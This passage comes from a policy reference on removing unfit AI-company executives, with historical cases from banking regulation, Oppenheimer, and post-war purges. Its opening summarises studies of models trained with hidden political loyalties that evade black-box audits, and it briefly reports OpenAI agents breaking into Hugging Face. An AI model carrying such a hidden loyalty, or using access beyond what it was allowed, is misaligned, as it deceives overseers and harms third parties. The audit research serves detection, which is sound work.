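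Later tests confirm that questioning a model achieves little. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) trained small open models to favour a particular politician in certain conversations, then tried five ways of getting them to reveal it. All five failed every time when the questioner did not have the politician's name. When the questioner had the name, the best technique for each of the three main models exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of answers. In models trained on a smaller share of examples that taught the loyalty, no technique exposed it in more than 1 answer in 30.

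Auditors investigating a removed leader would at least know which name to test. The 17 percent rate was 5 answers in 30, and the untrained versions of the models gave no such answers, so a patient auditor might find something. But Lamerton and Roger knew what they had planted and could recognise it. A real auditor would have to decide whether a flattering answer showed loyalty or just reflected press coverage of a famous executive. Comparing answers about similar people helps. When the auditors knew both the name and the circumstances that triggered the loyalty, one model showed it in 18 percent of answers about the politician it was loyal to and in 4 to 8 percent of answers about four others.

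Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from a set in which one in eight was tainted. It gave seven of them its top rating for concern, and five of those seven were tainted. A sample of 100 would contain about 12 tainted conversations on average, so the monitor probably gave fewer than half of the tainted ones its top rating. But one clear example is enough to start an investigation, which is a strong reason to preserve the data on the first day. A skilled attacker may still be able to make tainted data look innocent.

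*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours, including loyalties to countries, in 56 models. An AI investigator made ten guesses per attempt, and at least one was right in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58 percent with its best tool. The best tools helped much less with models trained by example and then trained harder not to confess.

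All these models were much smaller than the leading ones, whose developers and auditors both have better tools. On this evidence, an audit can find a secret loyalty but can't show that a model has none. A matching fingerprint can't show that either, because it proves only that the weights haven't changed since the fingerprint was taken. If the leader corrupted the model before then, the fingerprint will match the corrupted version.

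A successor with serious suspicions could go back to a model that predates them, or retrain from data that auditors have checked. Retraining a frontier model could take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Meanwhile, the company could limit what its current models may do and monitor them in use, as Banerjee and Aarne advise for models a company can't fully trust. Another developer's model could do some of the monitoring. The blog post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that models from different companies are unlikely to share a loyalty, and that there are few plausible beneficiaries to test for. This is reasonable if the suspected beneficiary is a single executive, but less so if it is a government that can put pressure on several companies.

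Government auditors have a similar weakness. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that the executive branch has a strong incentive to look for models that favour a company but no incentive to look for models that favour itself. Officials could therefore help audit a model that might serve a removed chief executive, unless they wanted him reinstated, as in Huang's case.

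### A timetable for the first day, week and quarter

The following timetable is this reference's own synthesis, and no developer or regulator has tested it. It assumes the board or regulator has already gathered its evidence and chosen a successor. Every step in the first week should be reversible, in case the inquiry clears the person.

| When | What to do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Just before notice | Sign the written order, test the recovery keys, confirm with the cloud company whose instructions count | Directors or regulator, with two security staff |
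| As he receives notice | Disable accounts, end open sessions, block access to weights and training systems, stop his AI agents | Security chief, with a second person checking |
| Rest of the first day | Announce the successor, replace signing keys, stop automatic deletion, copy records, freeze models and their instructions, take fingerprints, check export logs | Successor, security chief and outside lawyers |
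| First week | Move people who could act for him, suspend his advisory roles, ask a court to restrain his votes if he won't agree to a voting trust, give auditors the training data and his name | Successor, independent directors and lawyers |
| First month | Report early audit results, relax the freeze for models with a clean history, restrict the rest | Outside auditors and successor |
| End of the first quarter | Decide whether to reinstate, remove or seek a bar; settle the shares and board rights; appoint a permanent successor if he is not returning; retrain or retire suspect models; publish any bar in the register | Board for the post and the models, regulator or court for the bar and the votes |

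## Why similar cases end differently

Regulators can have a sound test for unfitness and the power to suspend people quickly, but still use both mainly against junior staff. Banking provides the best evidence, because American bank regulators must publish their final orders and British ones answer freedom-of-information requests. AI has no comparable record yet.

### How many senior managers Britain has punished

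By September 2020, more than four years after Britain's senior managers regime began, the FCA had opened 34 investigations involving a senior manager, and only one had led to a fine. The regime had by then spread to about 49,000 firms. The fine was for Jes Staley, who was running Barclays at the time and kept his job. According to FX Markets' *First-ever SMR fine lands with Barclays chief*, he had to pay £642,340 over his handling of a whistleblower's anonymous letter. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* later reported 64 investigations and still only one penalty, with more than half of the investigations unfinished.

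The regulator then began closing cases faster. Between January 2022 and late 2024, the FCA opened 24 investigations into senior managers and closed 31. Of the 30 closed cases for which it listed outcomes, two ended in fines or public censures, none in bans, and 28 without formal action. The count excludes Staley's later ban, which was still before the tribunal. HSF Kramer (2024), a law firm, put the share that ended without action at 93 percent and noted that the FCA's chief executive wanted no more than a third of cases to end that way.

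Some of those 28 people may have done nothing wrong, and a regulator that never cleared anyone would be alarming. But across all the FCA's work, a much smaller share of cases ends without action. FCA's *Enforcement data* reports that 44 percent of the operations the regulator closed in the year to March 2026 ended with no further action. The comparison is rough because the years differ and one operation can involve several people. The FCA banned 21 people that year but did not publish how senior they were. It did not restrict any senior manager's approval against that person's wishes in that year or the one before.

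Most of the executives the FCA did pursue had misled it or withheld information from it. It banned Staley for a misleading letter. According to Saunders, in *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*, it also decided to fine Fuenmayor, chief executive of the investment bank BancTrust, £99,600 for failing to disclose three matters. Dishonesty of this kind is much easier to prove than running a bank badly.

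### Whom American regulators bar

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises many banks. It once used its removal power mainly against their leaders. Lin and Menand (2022), in *The Banker Removal Power*, collected its orders from the 1980s onwards, and Lin (2023), in *Written Testimony of Da Lin*, gave the Senate the later figures:

| Years | People whom the Fed suspended, removed or barred |
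|---|---|
| 1984–88 | Officers or directors in 52 of 54 orders |
| 1989–93 | Presidents, chief executives, chairs or directors in over 75 percent of orders |
| 2008–09 | Lower-level employees in all 21 orders |
| 2015–19 | Low- and mid-level employees whom their banks had already dismissed, in 72 percent of orders |

Barring a dismissed teller is useful because it stops her from taking a job at another bank. The Fed recently barred a teller who the Fed said had taken $33,300 from two elderly customers, Banking Dive reported. But Congress created this power as a way to control senior bankers. Of the 190 orders from 1989 to 2019 that Lin studied, only three were for poor supervision or reckless management.

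The number of tellers cannot explain why the pattern reversed. Tellers greatly outnumber bank presidents, so one would expect more cases against them, but they were also in the majority in 1989. Lin suggests that the Fed may now get rid of executives by threatening them in private. If so, outsiders can't check how often it does this, and other bankers learn nothing from it.

Wells Fargo is a partial exception. By September 2016 the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over accounts opened without customers' permission. The Comptroller of the Currency barred its former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking for life in January 2020. So a regulator can punish the head of a very large bank, but in this case the ban came more than three years after the staff were dismissed.

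The SEC obtained 124 bars on company officers and directors in its 2024 financial year, but that total does not show how senior the people barred were. In a 2008 study, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin traced 2,206 people whom US authorities had held responsible for misleading company accounts between 1978 and 2006. They found that 93 percent had lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement period. The study could not include people whom the authorities never named.

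Firm size also seems to affect the outcome. A 2012 study by Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, compared SEC actions against large and small brokerage firms. For similar violations and similar harm to investors, employees of large firms were less likely to be banned from the industry. Cases against large firms were also more likely to penalise only the firm. The cases are about twenty years old, so they are better evidence of a tendency than of today's rate. If the tendency persists, it would favour executives of frontier developers, which are large firms with good lawyers.

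### Why the most senior people escape

The British bank HBOS needed a £20 billion bailout in the 2008 crisis. A UK parliamentary commission's report, *An accident waiting to happen*, put the main responsibility on its chairman, Lord Stevenson, and two chief executives, Sir James Crosby and Andy Hornby. Yet the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time, investigated only one senior manager, Peter Cummings, who ran corporate lending. It fined him £500,000 and partly banned him.

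Green, a barrister, reviewed these decisions for the FSA's successors in *Report into the FSA's enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS* (2015). The FSA had accepted that Hornby's conduct met the legal threshold for an investigation, but decided in March 2010 not to open one. Green called that decision unreasonable. One former FSA official told him that "the people most culpable were let off".

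Responsibility at HBOS was spread across many people. The FSA's guidance required evidence of "personal culpability", but committees had set the bank's strategy over several years. Cummings ran a single division, so the FSA had plenty of material on him, and it hardly considered anyone else. Lin describes the same difficulty in America, where the legal test is who committed or knew about a particular act. In one quarter, JPMorgan Chase exceeded its internal risk limits more than 330 times. Top executives received reports of this but largely ignored them or allowed the limits to rise. At Larkfield, the chief executive could point to several committees that had approved a dangerous release before he did.

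Officials also told Green that cases against senior managers were extremely hard to win, and that they wanted a reasonable prospect of success before they began to investigate. When Cummings threatened to take the FSA to court, the FSA withdrew its decision and settled. Green thought the settlement was reasonable, given the risk of losing. A teller accused of taking $33,300 can seldom afford to make that kind of threat.

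Officials may hold back because they fear damaging the firm. When Congress narrowed the removal power in 1966, a Senate committee warned that removal could harm "the financial system as a whole". That fear can't explain much of officials' restraint at HBOS, because Lloyds had already rescued the bank. It would be much stronger at an AI developer whose models the government uses. Investors' alarm at losing Jensen Huang shows how damaging a leader's removal can look.

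Settled cases are hard to compare with later ones because they often leave no finding about the person. After the SEC settled with Elon Musk over his Tesla tweet, nobody could cite the case to show what makes a chief executive unfit. The FCA also prefers agreement. In the year to March 2026, its enforcement specialists supported 124 voluntary measures by firms and 13 that the regulator imposed.

Officials often give no reasons for doing nothing. After Green's report, the regulators spent six years investigating former HBOS managers and gathered more than 2 million documents. The Bank of England explained that by then legal time limits had ruled out fines and left only a ban. In 2022 the regulators closed the investigations without action. *Bank and FCA end probe into HBOS bankers with no action* (Graham, 2022) reports that the Bank would not reveal whether it had found no wrongdoing or lacked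 evidence. It also notes that Crosby had once been deputy chairman of the FSA. Green's summary of what went wrong does not mention favouritism, but the suspicion is hard to dispel without published reasons. Politicians explain themselves even less. President Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive in August 2025 and praised him days later, without publishing a finding either time.

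### The Oppenheimer hearing

Officials can also use a power of exclusion against someone who has annoyed them. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and later advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1947 the commission cleared him for secret work, knowing that he had Communist friends and relatives and that in 1943 he had given security officers a false account of an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. In 1949 he and other advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. This angered Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953.

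That November, William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended his clearance in December. Its charges were mostly about old associations but also covered his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and sent Strauss reports of his discussions with his lawyers. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance, so he couldn't see secret documents that the commission's lawyer could use.

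The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On June 29, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commissioners agreed by four votes to one, citing his associations and defects of character.

The commission's one respectable argument was that Oppenheimer had lied to security officers in 1943, as he admitted at the hearing, and a fitness rule should cover that. But the commission knew about the lie when it cleared him in 1947. The stricter security standard in force by 1954 might explain part of the change, but the dispute over the hydrogen bomb and the arrival of Strauss probably explain more.

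On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance. Oppenheimer had died in 1967, so the correction did nothing for his career. As an adviser, he could not have launched or withheld a weapon, and excluding him mainly removed a critic from debates about nuclear policy.

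### OpenAI's three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack.

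OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also alleged a further breach of trust but did not describe it.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni called the official reason a pretext and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's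 commitment to safety* (2026).

Koch (2026) and two other supporters of whistleblowers argued in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI polices its safety staff strictly but not its own behaviour. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, found the reasons given to the researchers weak and thought it suspicious that each had received a different one.

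The Wall Street Journal later traced the dismissals to a leak inquiry, in reporting carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A news site had published design details of OpenAI's newest model on September 1. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. A spokeswoman said using the messaging app Signal was not approved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, but the spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing secrets, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. OpenAI has since alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing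 details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

According to the Journal, OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, which makes it less likely that the company invented a reason to punish critics. But nothing public shows that any of the three was the source. The inquiry may also have been unintentionally biased, because investigators looking for a leak would naturally start with people who talked to outsiders, and some safety researchers at OpenAI did that as part of their work.

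Sam Altman received far more careful treatment after his dismissal in 2023. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for months, and OpenAI published a summary. The three researchers say they never received a written explanation. The cases aren't equivalent, since a company can replace a researcher more easily than a chief executive. But the difference in care is hard to justify by the danger each person posed, because the researchers had far less power to harm the public.

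### Comparing actions with qualifying cases

To tell whether a regulator is generally inconsistent, a reviewer has to find the known cases at each level of seniority that met the legal test for action, then count how many led to action. Individual stories can't show this. Suppose the regulator acted in 30 of 100 such cases against junior people and in one of 20 against senior people. The rates would be 30 percent and 5 percent.

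Chance is an unlikely explanation. If rank made no difference and the 31 actions fell at random among the 120 cases, one or none would involve a senior person only about one time in 75. But the gap would not prove favouritism either, because the cases may differ in kind:

| Type of case | Junior cases | Actions | Senior cases | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 80 | 29 (36%) | 0 | None possible |
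| Poor supervision | 20 | 1 (5%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Total | 100 | 30 (30%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |

Here the regulator treats juniors and seniors alike when they do the same thing, but it rarely acts against poor supervision, which was the seniors' failing. A better legal test might help, but replacing biased officials would not. Lin proposes a similar test for failed banks, under which negligence would be enough to bar the directors and senior officers responsible for supervising them. If outcomes still differed between supervision cases with equally strong evidence, favouritism would become a more likely explanation.

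The count of qualifying cases can also mislead. Senior people may hide misconduct better, which would make the true gap larger. They may also resign quietly under pressure, so a case listed as "no action" may really have been a removal. Reviewers should include complaints that officials never opened, record any resignation and, where possible, judge each file with the name and rank removed. The Fed's figures can't support this calculation because nobody has counted the qualifying cases behind them.

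An AI regulator might see only a handful of cases a year, too few for percentages to mean much. It could instead compare pairs of similar cases, such as two executives who each hid a failed safety test, and explain why only one lost his job.

### Which remedies would help

Mandatory triggers for an inquiry would deal with the failure to open cases. If the law had required an inquiry into the chief executive of any large bank that needed a rescue, the FSA would have had to investigate Hornby in 2009. For AI, a trigger might be a log showing that an executive switched off a model's monitoring, or a safety result missing from the board's papers.

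Rigid triggers can produce unjust removals, though. American law used to bar anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty from banking, with few exceptions, unless the FDIC consented. In 2012 Wells Fargo dismissed Richard Eggers, a 68-year-old customer service worker, because he had used a cardboard coin in a laundromat washing machine in 1963. He eventually obtained a waiver, and in 2022 Congress exempted most offences more than seven years old. The Allies had similar trouble with automatic categories when they removed Nazis from public life after 1945. Oppenheimer's case also began partly with a trigger, because a 1953 presidential order required agencies to review old security files under the stricter standard.

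A clever executive can also stay just short of a trigger that he knows about, while an honest one may cross it by accident. In 1966 the Senate committee feared that vague standards would let regulators remove bankers over "a difference of opinion". Precise triggers reduce that danger but increase the risk of punishing someone for a technicality. The best compromise is to make the inquiry mandatory and leave most removals to judgement:

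- A credible written allegation obliges the regulator to open a case but puts no restriction on the person.
- Documents showing that an executive gave his board a false safety result oblige it to suspend his power to release models, with a judge's review within days.
- A court's finding that he defrauded his overseers obliges it to remove him, unless it publishes a waiver with reasons.

If regulators published their reasons, outsiders could compare similar cases. Lin and Menand could study the Fed's orders in detail partly because Congress in 1989 required the Fed to publish them, but that requirement doesn't cover cases that regulators decline to pursue. An AI regulator could publish a short explanation, without naming the person, whenever it closes a serious case without action. Because the industry has so few companies, readers would often guess the name, so the regulator might have to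 withhold some details until the person has left the post.

Someone other than the official who must win the case should decide whether to open it. Green recommended a proper system for decisions made before a case goes to investigators, as A&O Shearman's *Final Report on the Enforcement Actions Following the Failure of HBOS Published* (2015) summarises. A separate office could record every complaint and open a case whenever one meets the threshold, without weighing the cost of a trial or a minister's displeasure. But an office with no other work may pursue weak cases for too long. Congress let its independent counsel law lapse in 1999 after both parties made similar complaints.

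The time limit on fines at HBOS protected managers whom the FSA had been slow to investigate, but a deadline for the regulator's own decision would help people who are innocent. Long inquiries can damage careers without evidence of wrongdoing, and the legal costs may exceed any fine, as a compliance consultant told City AM (*FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*). A law could give the regulator 90 days to decide whether to charge someone, and allow extensions only when a judge agrees that the person under investigation has caused the delay. Without such extensions, a wealthy executive could stall until the deadline passed.

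These measures work only if someone reports the misconduct. The FCA received 1,369 whistleblower disclosures in the year to March 2026, and says more than 40 percent led to direct action. A developer should have to give written reasons whenever it fires someone who works on safety or deals with outside evaluators, and show its evidence to a reviewer whom its executives can't remove. The reviewer could keep model designs secret while checking whether the employee had leaked them. This would protect honest critics without giving immunity to an engineer who sold the weights and then claimed to be a whistleblower. At OpenAI, such a review would have let someone outside management test the leak allegation before the three researchers lost their jobs.

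## How changed strategic priorities undo removal rules

A government can apply a removal rule for years and then stop because it needs the people the rule excludes. The Allies did this in Germany after 1945, where they set out to remove Nazis from positions of influence and largely gave up within about five years. The comparison concerns only how governments treat their own rules, since Nazi officials and AI executives have almost nothing in common. The German case is useful because the American occupiers counted people at every stage.

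### Denazification in the American zone

At Potsdam in August 1945, the Allies agreed to remove Nazi Party members who had been "more than nominal participants" from public office and from responsible positions in important private firms. About 8 million Germans had belonged to the party, so the occupiers needed a quick way to sort them. The US military government (OMGUS) described the method in its report *Denazification (Cumulative Review)* (1948). Anyone who held or wanted a significant post filled in a long questionnaire, the *Fragebogen*. Officials checked the answers against party files and put the person in one of five groups, from mandatory removal to evidence of anti-Nazi activity. They generally treated people who had joined the party before May 1937 as active Nazis, whose removal was mandatory.

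The Americans soon widened the rule. In August 1945 they extended it to rich and influential Nazis who held no public post. A rule based on a list of job titles would also miss people at an AI company who had influence but held none of the listed jobs. In September the Americans restricted party members in business to ordinary labour and made employers criminally liable for keeping them in better jobs. By the end of May 1946, officials had assessed about 1.5 million people and removed or excluded about 308,000, not counting those who lost business jobs under the September law.

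OMGUS claims that the removals did not disrupt essential work in German finance, where one in three people screened lost their positions. Other places suffered badly, such as the small Bavarian town of Wasserburg, which lost 20 doctors, possibly all it had.

In March 1946 the Americans handed the work to German tribunals under a new law. Every adult in the zone had to register, and tribunals assigned those they tried to one of five categories: major offender, offender, lesser offender, follower or exonerated. The US high commissioner published the results four years later (McCloy (1950), in *The Present Status of Denazification*):

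| US zone, up to September 30, 1950 | People |
|---|---|
| Registered | 13,416,101 |
| Chargeable under the law | 3,669,239 |
| Amnestied by prosecutors | 2,456,731 |
| Major offenders and offenders | 24,296 |
| Lesser offenders | 106,995 |
| Followers | 487,996 |
| Permanently ineligible for public office | 23,616 |

The permanent bar therefore reached about one in 155 of the people whom the law covered.

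### How the German rule lost its force

Reclassification accounted for part of the decline. By March 1947 the German authorities had dealt with 42,942 people whom American officials had marked for mandatory removal. They classed 62.5 percent of them as followers, who usually paid a fine, and only 19 percent as lesser offenders or worse. OMGUS explains that American officials had gone by rank and membership, whereas the tribunals looked at evidence of what each person had done. This defence is fair but incomplete. According to the AlliiertenMuseum, a Berlin museum of the occupation, incriminating documents were hard to find, and sworn statements from friends and neighbours helped put most people in the follower category. Germans called these statements Persil certificates, after a washing powder.

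McCloy adds that tribunals of neighbours judged people on their daily behaviour. A rich party donor who had treated his workers well might get off lightly, while a postman who had denounced people to the secret police would not. Staff who like their chief executive might make the same mistake and judge him by how he treats them.

Amnesties took far more people out of the tribunal process. One in August 1946 covered those born after January 1, 1919, and another that December covered people who were poor or seriously disabled. Neither applied to people classed as major offenders or offenders. Without the amnesties, the tribunals could not have coped. In March 1947, OMGUS estimated that the remaining cases would take eight and a half years at the current rate.

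The order of the trials did the most damage. The regulations called for serious cases to be heard first, but minor party members pressed for early hearings so that they could return to their old jobs, while the worst offenders had good reason to wait. Amendments in October 1947 and March 1948 let prosecutors reduce the charges and let most people still awaiting trial return to business, except in key positions. The Americans also set May 1, 1948, as the date for finishing first trials. According to McCloy, Germans were "too tired of the whole business to care very much" by the time many of the serious cases came up.

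The Cold War began in the same period, and Washington increasingly wanted a stable West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union. This motive is hard to separate from the backlog, because a rule that covered more than a quarter of the adults in the zone would have needed relaxing anyway. McCloy feared that millions of "second-class citizens" and their families would become a permanent source of unrest. But that argument applies only to minor members and does not justify letting a senior official benefit from the delay.

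The other three occupying powers also made exceptions for people they needed. The British required questionnaires only from people who held or sought responsible positions. Because about 90 percent of German lawyers had joined the Nazi Party, the British let "nominal" Nazis fill half of the legal service. The French dismissed three-quarters of the teachers in their zone, then rehired many of them because the schools could not run without them. McCloy alleges that seriously incriminated Nazis in the Soviet zone regained influence by supporting the Communist regime. He was not a neutral witness, but former Nazis did reach senior positions in East Germany.

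Tribunals in the American zone classed 2.5 percent of the people they examined closely as major offenders or offenders, compared with 0.1 percent in the French zone. GHDI's *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones*, from a collection of documents on German history, warns that the zones kept different kinds of records. The gap fits the usual view that the Americans were the strictest, but it doesn't measure how much stricter they were.

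### The return of the officials

German authorities had been reinstating people since the tribunals opened. In Bavaria, according to the historian Frederick Taylor, they reinstated 75 percent of the officials the Americans had dismissed. In May 1951, a West German law gave officials who had lost their posts at the end of the war a right to reinstatement, and it required public employers to hire a quota of them. Many of these officials were refugees from the lost eastern territories whom nobody had accused of anything, which made the law easy to support, and no member of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, voted against it.

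The law also covered officials whom the Allies had dismissed for Nazi activity. According to JTA's *Reinstatement and Pensions for Gestapo Men Demanded in Germany*, they could claim reinstatement and a full pension unless they had been career members of the Gestapo or the SD security service, or a tribunal had classed them as leading Nazis. A refugee party in the government soon demanded reinstatement for these excluded groups too. In 1954 parliament approved an amnesty for certain crimes committed around the end of the war and punished with sentences of three years or less. The amnesty also protected an estimated 60,000 people who had been living under false names to escape the Allies, according to JTA's *Bundestag Approves Amnesty Bill Benefiting Convicted Nazis*.

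### Operation Paperclip

The United States made its most deliberate exceptions for scientists. Under Operation Paperclip, it brought in more than 1,500 German specialists, many of them experts on rockets and aircraft. President Truman approved the programme in September 1946 on condition that it exclude anyone who had been more than a nominal participant in the Nazi Party, nearly the same test as the one set at Potsdam.

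Wernher von Braun, the leading rocket engineer, had joined the Nazi party and held a commission in the SS. In 1947 the American military government in Germany reported that he was a potential security threat. The agency that ran Paperclip wanted to keep him and asked for unfavourable reports like this one to be revised. A new report in 1948 concluded that he might not be a threat, although the facts of his past were the same.

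Supporters of Paperclip could reply that the Soviet Union would have taken these men if America had not. In October 1946 the Soviets moved more than 2,000 German specialists east, many against their will. This is a serious argument for employing von Braun, but it doesn't justify altering his file. The government could have recorded that he had been an SS officer, that it needed him anyway, and what work he was allowed to do. Later officials would then have known what risk they were accepting. Instead, some of the facts took decades to come out. Arthur Rudolph had managed production at a German rocket factory that used slave labour, and later ran NASA's Saturn V rocket programme. He left the United States only in 1984, after the Justice Department investigated him.

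Paperclip is the closest of the post-war cases to frontier AI, because two rival powers wanted the same small group of people with rare technical skills. A developer's chief executive might be easier to replace than von Braun was, since much of the skill belongs to the company's staff, but officials may still believe that they cannot do without the chief executive.

### Japan's purge and its reversal

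The American-led occupation of Japan screened 717,415 people and barred 201,815 of them, about 28 percent, from public office. Most of those barred were former military officers. The purge hardly touched the civil service, because the occupiers governed through it.

Starting in 1947, American policy shifted from reforming Japan to strengthening it as an ally against communism, which historians call the Reverse Course. By 1951 the authorities had let most of the excluded people return. The occupiers had barred one of them, Ichirō Hatoyama, in 1946 when he was about to become prime minister. He became prime minister in 1954.

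The authorities continued to remove people, but their targets changed. Between 1948 and 1952, the Japanese government and private companies, with American encouragement, dismissed more than 27,000 suspected communists and sympathisers. Officials could redirect a fitness test for AI executives in a similar way. If they stopped using it against a useful but reckless executive, they might start using it against researchers who opposed military work. This is another reason for the rule to list specific acts and leave out words like "disloyal".

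### Iraq, where the purge went too far

In Iraq, the Coalition Provisional Authority excluded too many people too quickly. On May 16, 2003, soon after the American-led invasion, it barred senior members of the formerly ruling Baath Party from public employment. It also removed all full party members from the top three levels of management in every ministry and in public institutions such as universities and hospitals. Estimates of how many people lost their jobs range from about 30,000 to 100,000, including thousands of teachers. Many had joined the party because a public-sector career depended on it.

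A week later a second order dissolved the army and other security bodies, which put about 400,000 people out of work. Ministries lost experienced managers while looting and violence were spreading, and some dismissed officers joined the insurgency. Historians can't easily tell how much of the violence each order caused, and the invasion would have met resistance anyway. But few people now defend the first order in its original form. The American administrator began to relax it in April 2004 so that teachers could return.

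Iraq's parliament reformed the system in January 2008, after more than four and a half years under a defective rule. The new law restored jobs and pensions to many low-ranking former Baath Party members, but it also extended the exclusions to the judiciary.

Iraq is the strongest evidence that a government can be right to relax a removal rule. The de-Baathification order used party rank as a stand-in for danger and caught many people who posed none. Relaxing a rule for that reason makes it more accurate. In Operation Paperclip, by contrast, nobody had discovered that von Braun was less of a Nazi than his file indicated. When a rule is relaxed, it helps to ask whether officials have learned something new about the people it excludes, or only how much they need them.

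A removal rule for AI developers could empty a company, though not a country's schools and ministries, because it would cover perhaps a few hundred people. If a regulator removed every senior manager at a developer after one executive hid a safety test, it might also remove the people who understood the model's dangers.

### ZTE and the exchange of a ban for a purge

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had illegally sent American technology to Iran and North Korea. In March 2017 it settled with the US Commerce Department, which agreed to suspend a ban on supplying it with American goods. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE made claims about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. It admitted in March 2018 that the letters contained false statements, according to an order by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office. The department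 activated the ban on April 15.

The ban threatened ZTE's survival because the company depended on American components. In May, President Trump tweeted that he had told the Commerce Department to get ZTE back into business. A new settlement followed in June. According to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*, ZTE had to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and, for ten years, accept a compliance team chosen by the department. The Express Tribune reported that ZTE also had to replace two boards of directors within 30 days and dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or above.

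Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, said Trump had agreed to lift the ban as a personal favour to China's president. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) defended the settlement as a way to change ZTE's behaviour and set a precedent for monitoring. It could impose a new ban if ZTE broke the rules again within ten years. In July it lifted the existing ban, announcing that ZTE had replaced its entire board and senior leadership.

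Both accounts can be true. Trump relaxed the penalty for diplomatic reasons, but the settlement still removed people, unlike the 2017 one. The United States could demand this because ZTE would have collapsed without American parts. A government that supplies an AI developer with something essential, such as permission to buy chips, could also demand a change of leadership.

The ZTE settlement was crude, because it required executives to be removed for their rank without a finding that each had done wrong. It is also a poor guide to how the US government would treat an American company. The government could have let ZTE fail without weakening its own armed forces, but it would weaken them by letting a developer fail whose models they used every day.

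### How the government became a shareholder in Intel

On August 7, 2025, Trump wrote that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". He was alluding to Tan's reported investments in companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party and army, according to Global Finance's *Intel CEO Sells Stake to US*. In 2023, a House committee had written to Tan about such investments. Trump later said he had acted because of a letter from a senator (Fortune, 2025).

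Four days after the demand, Trump met Tan and praised him. Windows Central's *The US government now owns nearly 10% of Intel* attributes the change of mind to the meeting. On August 22 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 percent stake. Most of the money came from grants that the previous administration had already promised to Intel.

No official body publicly examined Tan's investments between Trump's demand that he resign and the share purchase. Tan may have reassured Trump with good evidence, since investing in Chinese companies is often legal and is common among venture capitalists. But the share purchase did not remove any conflict of interest Tan had on August 7. If he had none, Trump had called for his resignation on the basis of a letter.

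The stake also changed the government's interests, although the government has no seat on Intel's board. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) described the shares as non-voting, but Chowdhry (2025) wrote in *Intel* that the government would vote with the board. If Chowdhry is right, nearly a tenth of the votes would usually support the directors in a dispute with other shareholders, making it harder for those shareholders to force out a chief executive the board wants to keep.

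The government would also lose money if removing him lowered the share price. Its shares were worth about $10.7 billion at $24.80, the closing price on the day of the deal. A 24 percent fall, about what Nvidia's shares lost in Jensen Huang's absence, would have cost the government about $2.6 billion. A minister who has boasted about the profit may not want to explain a loss of that size, even if the Treasury can absorb it.

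### Does competition with China protect AI executives?

American officials have often argued that safety rules must not slow the country in its race with China. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance and proposed removing regulations that got in the way. These statements reflect the administration's priorities, but they concern rules for companies and models, so they don't show how it would treat an unfit executive.

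Government purchases are better evidence, because they make the government dependent on the supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It announced the xAI contract about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. This suggests that a serious public failure did not outweigh the military's wish for several suppliers. The award was not a decision about Elon Musk's fitness, since the Pentagon had probably been negotiating for months and the posts came from a faulty model.

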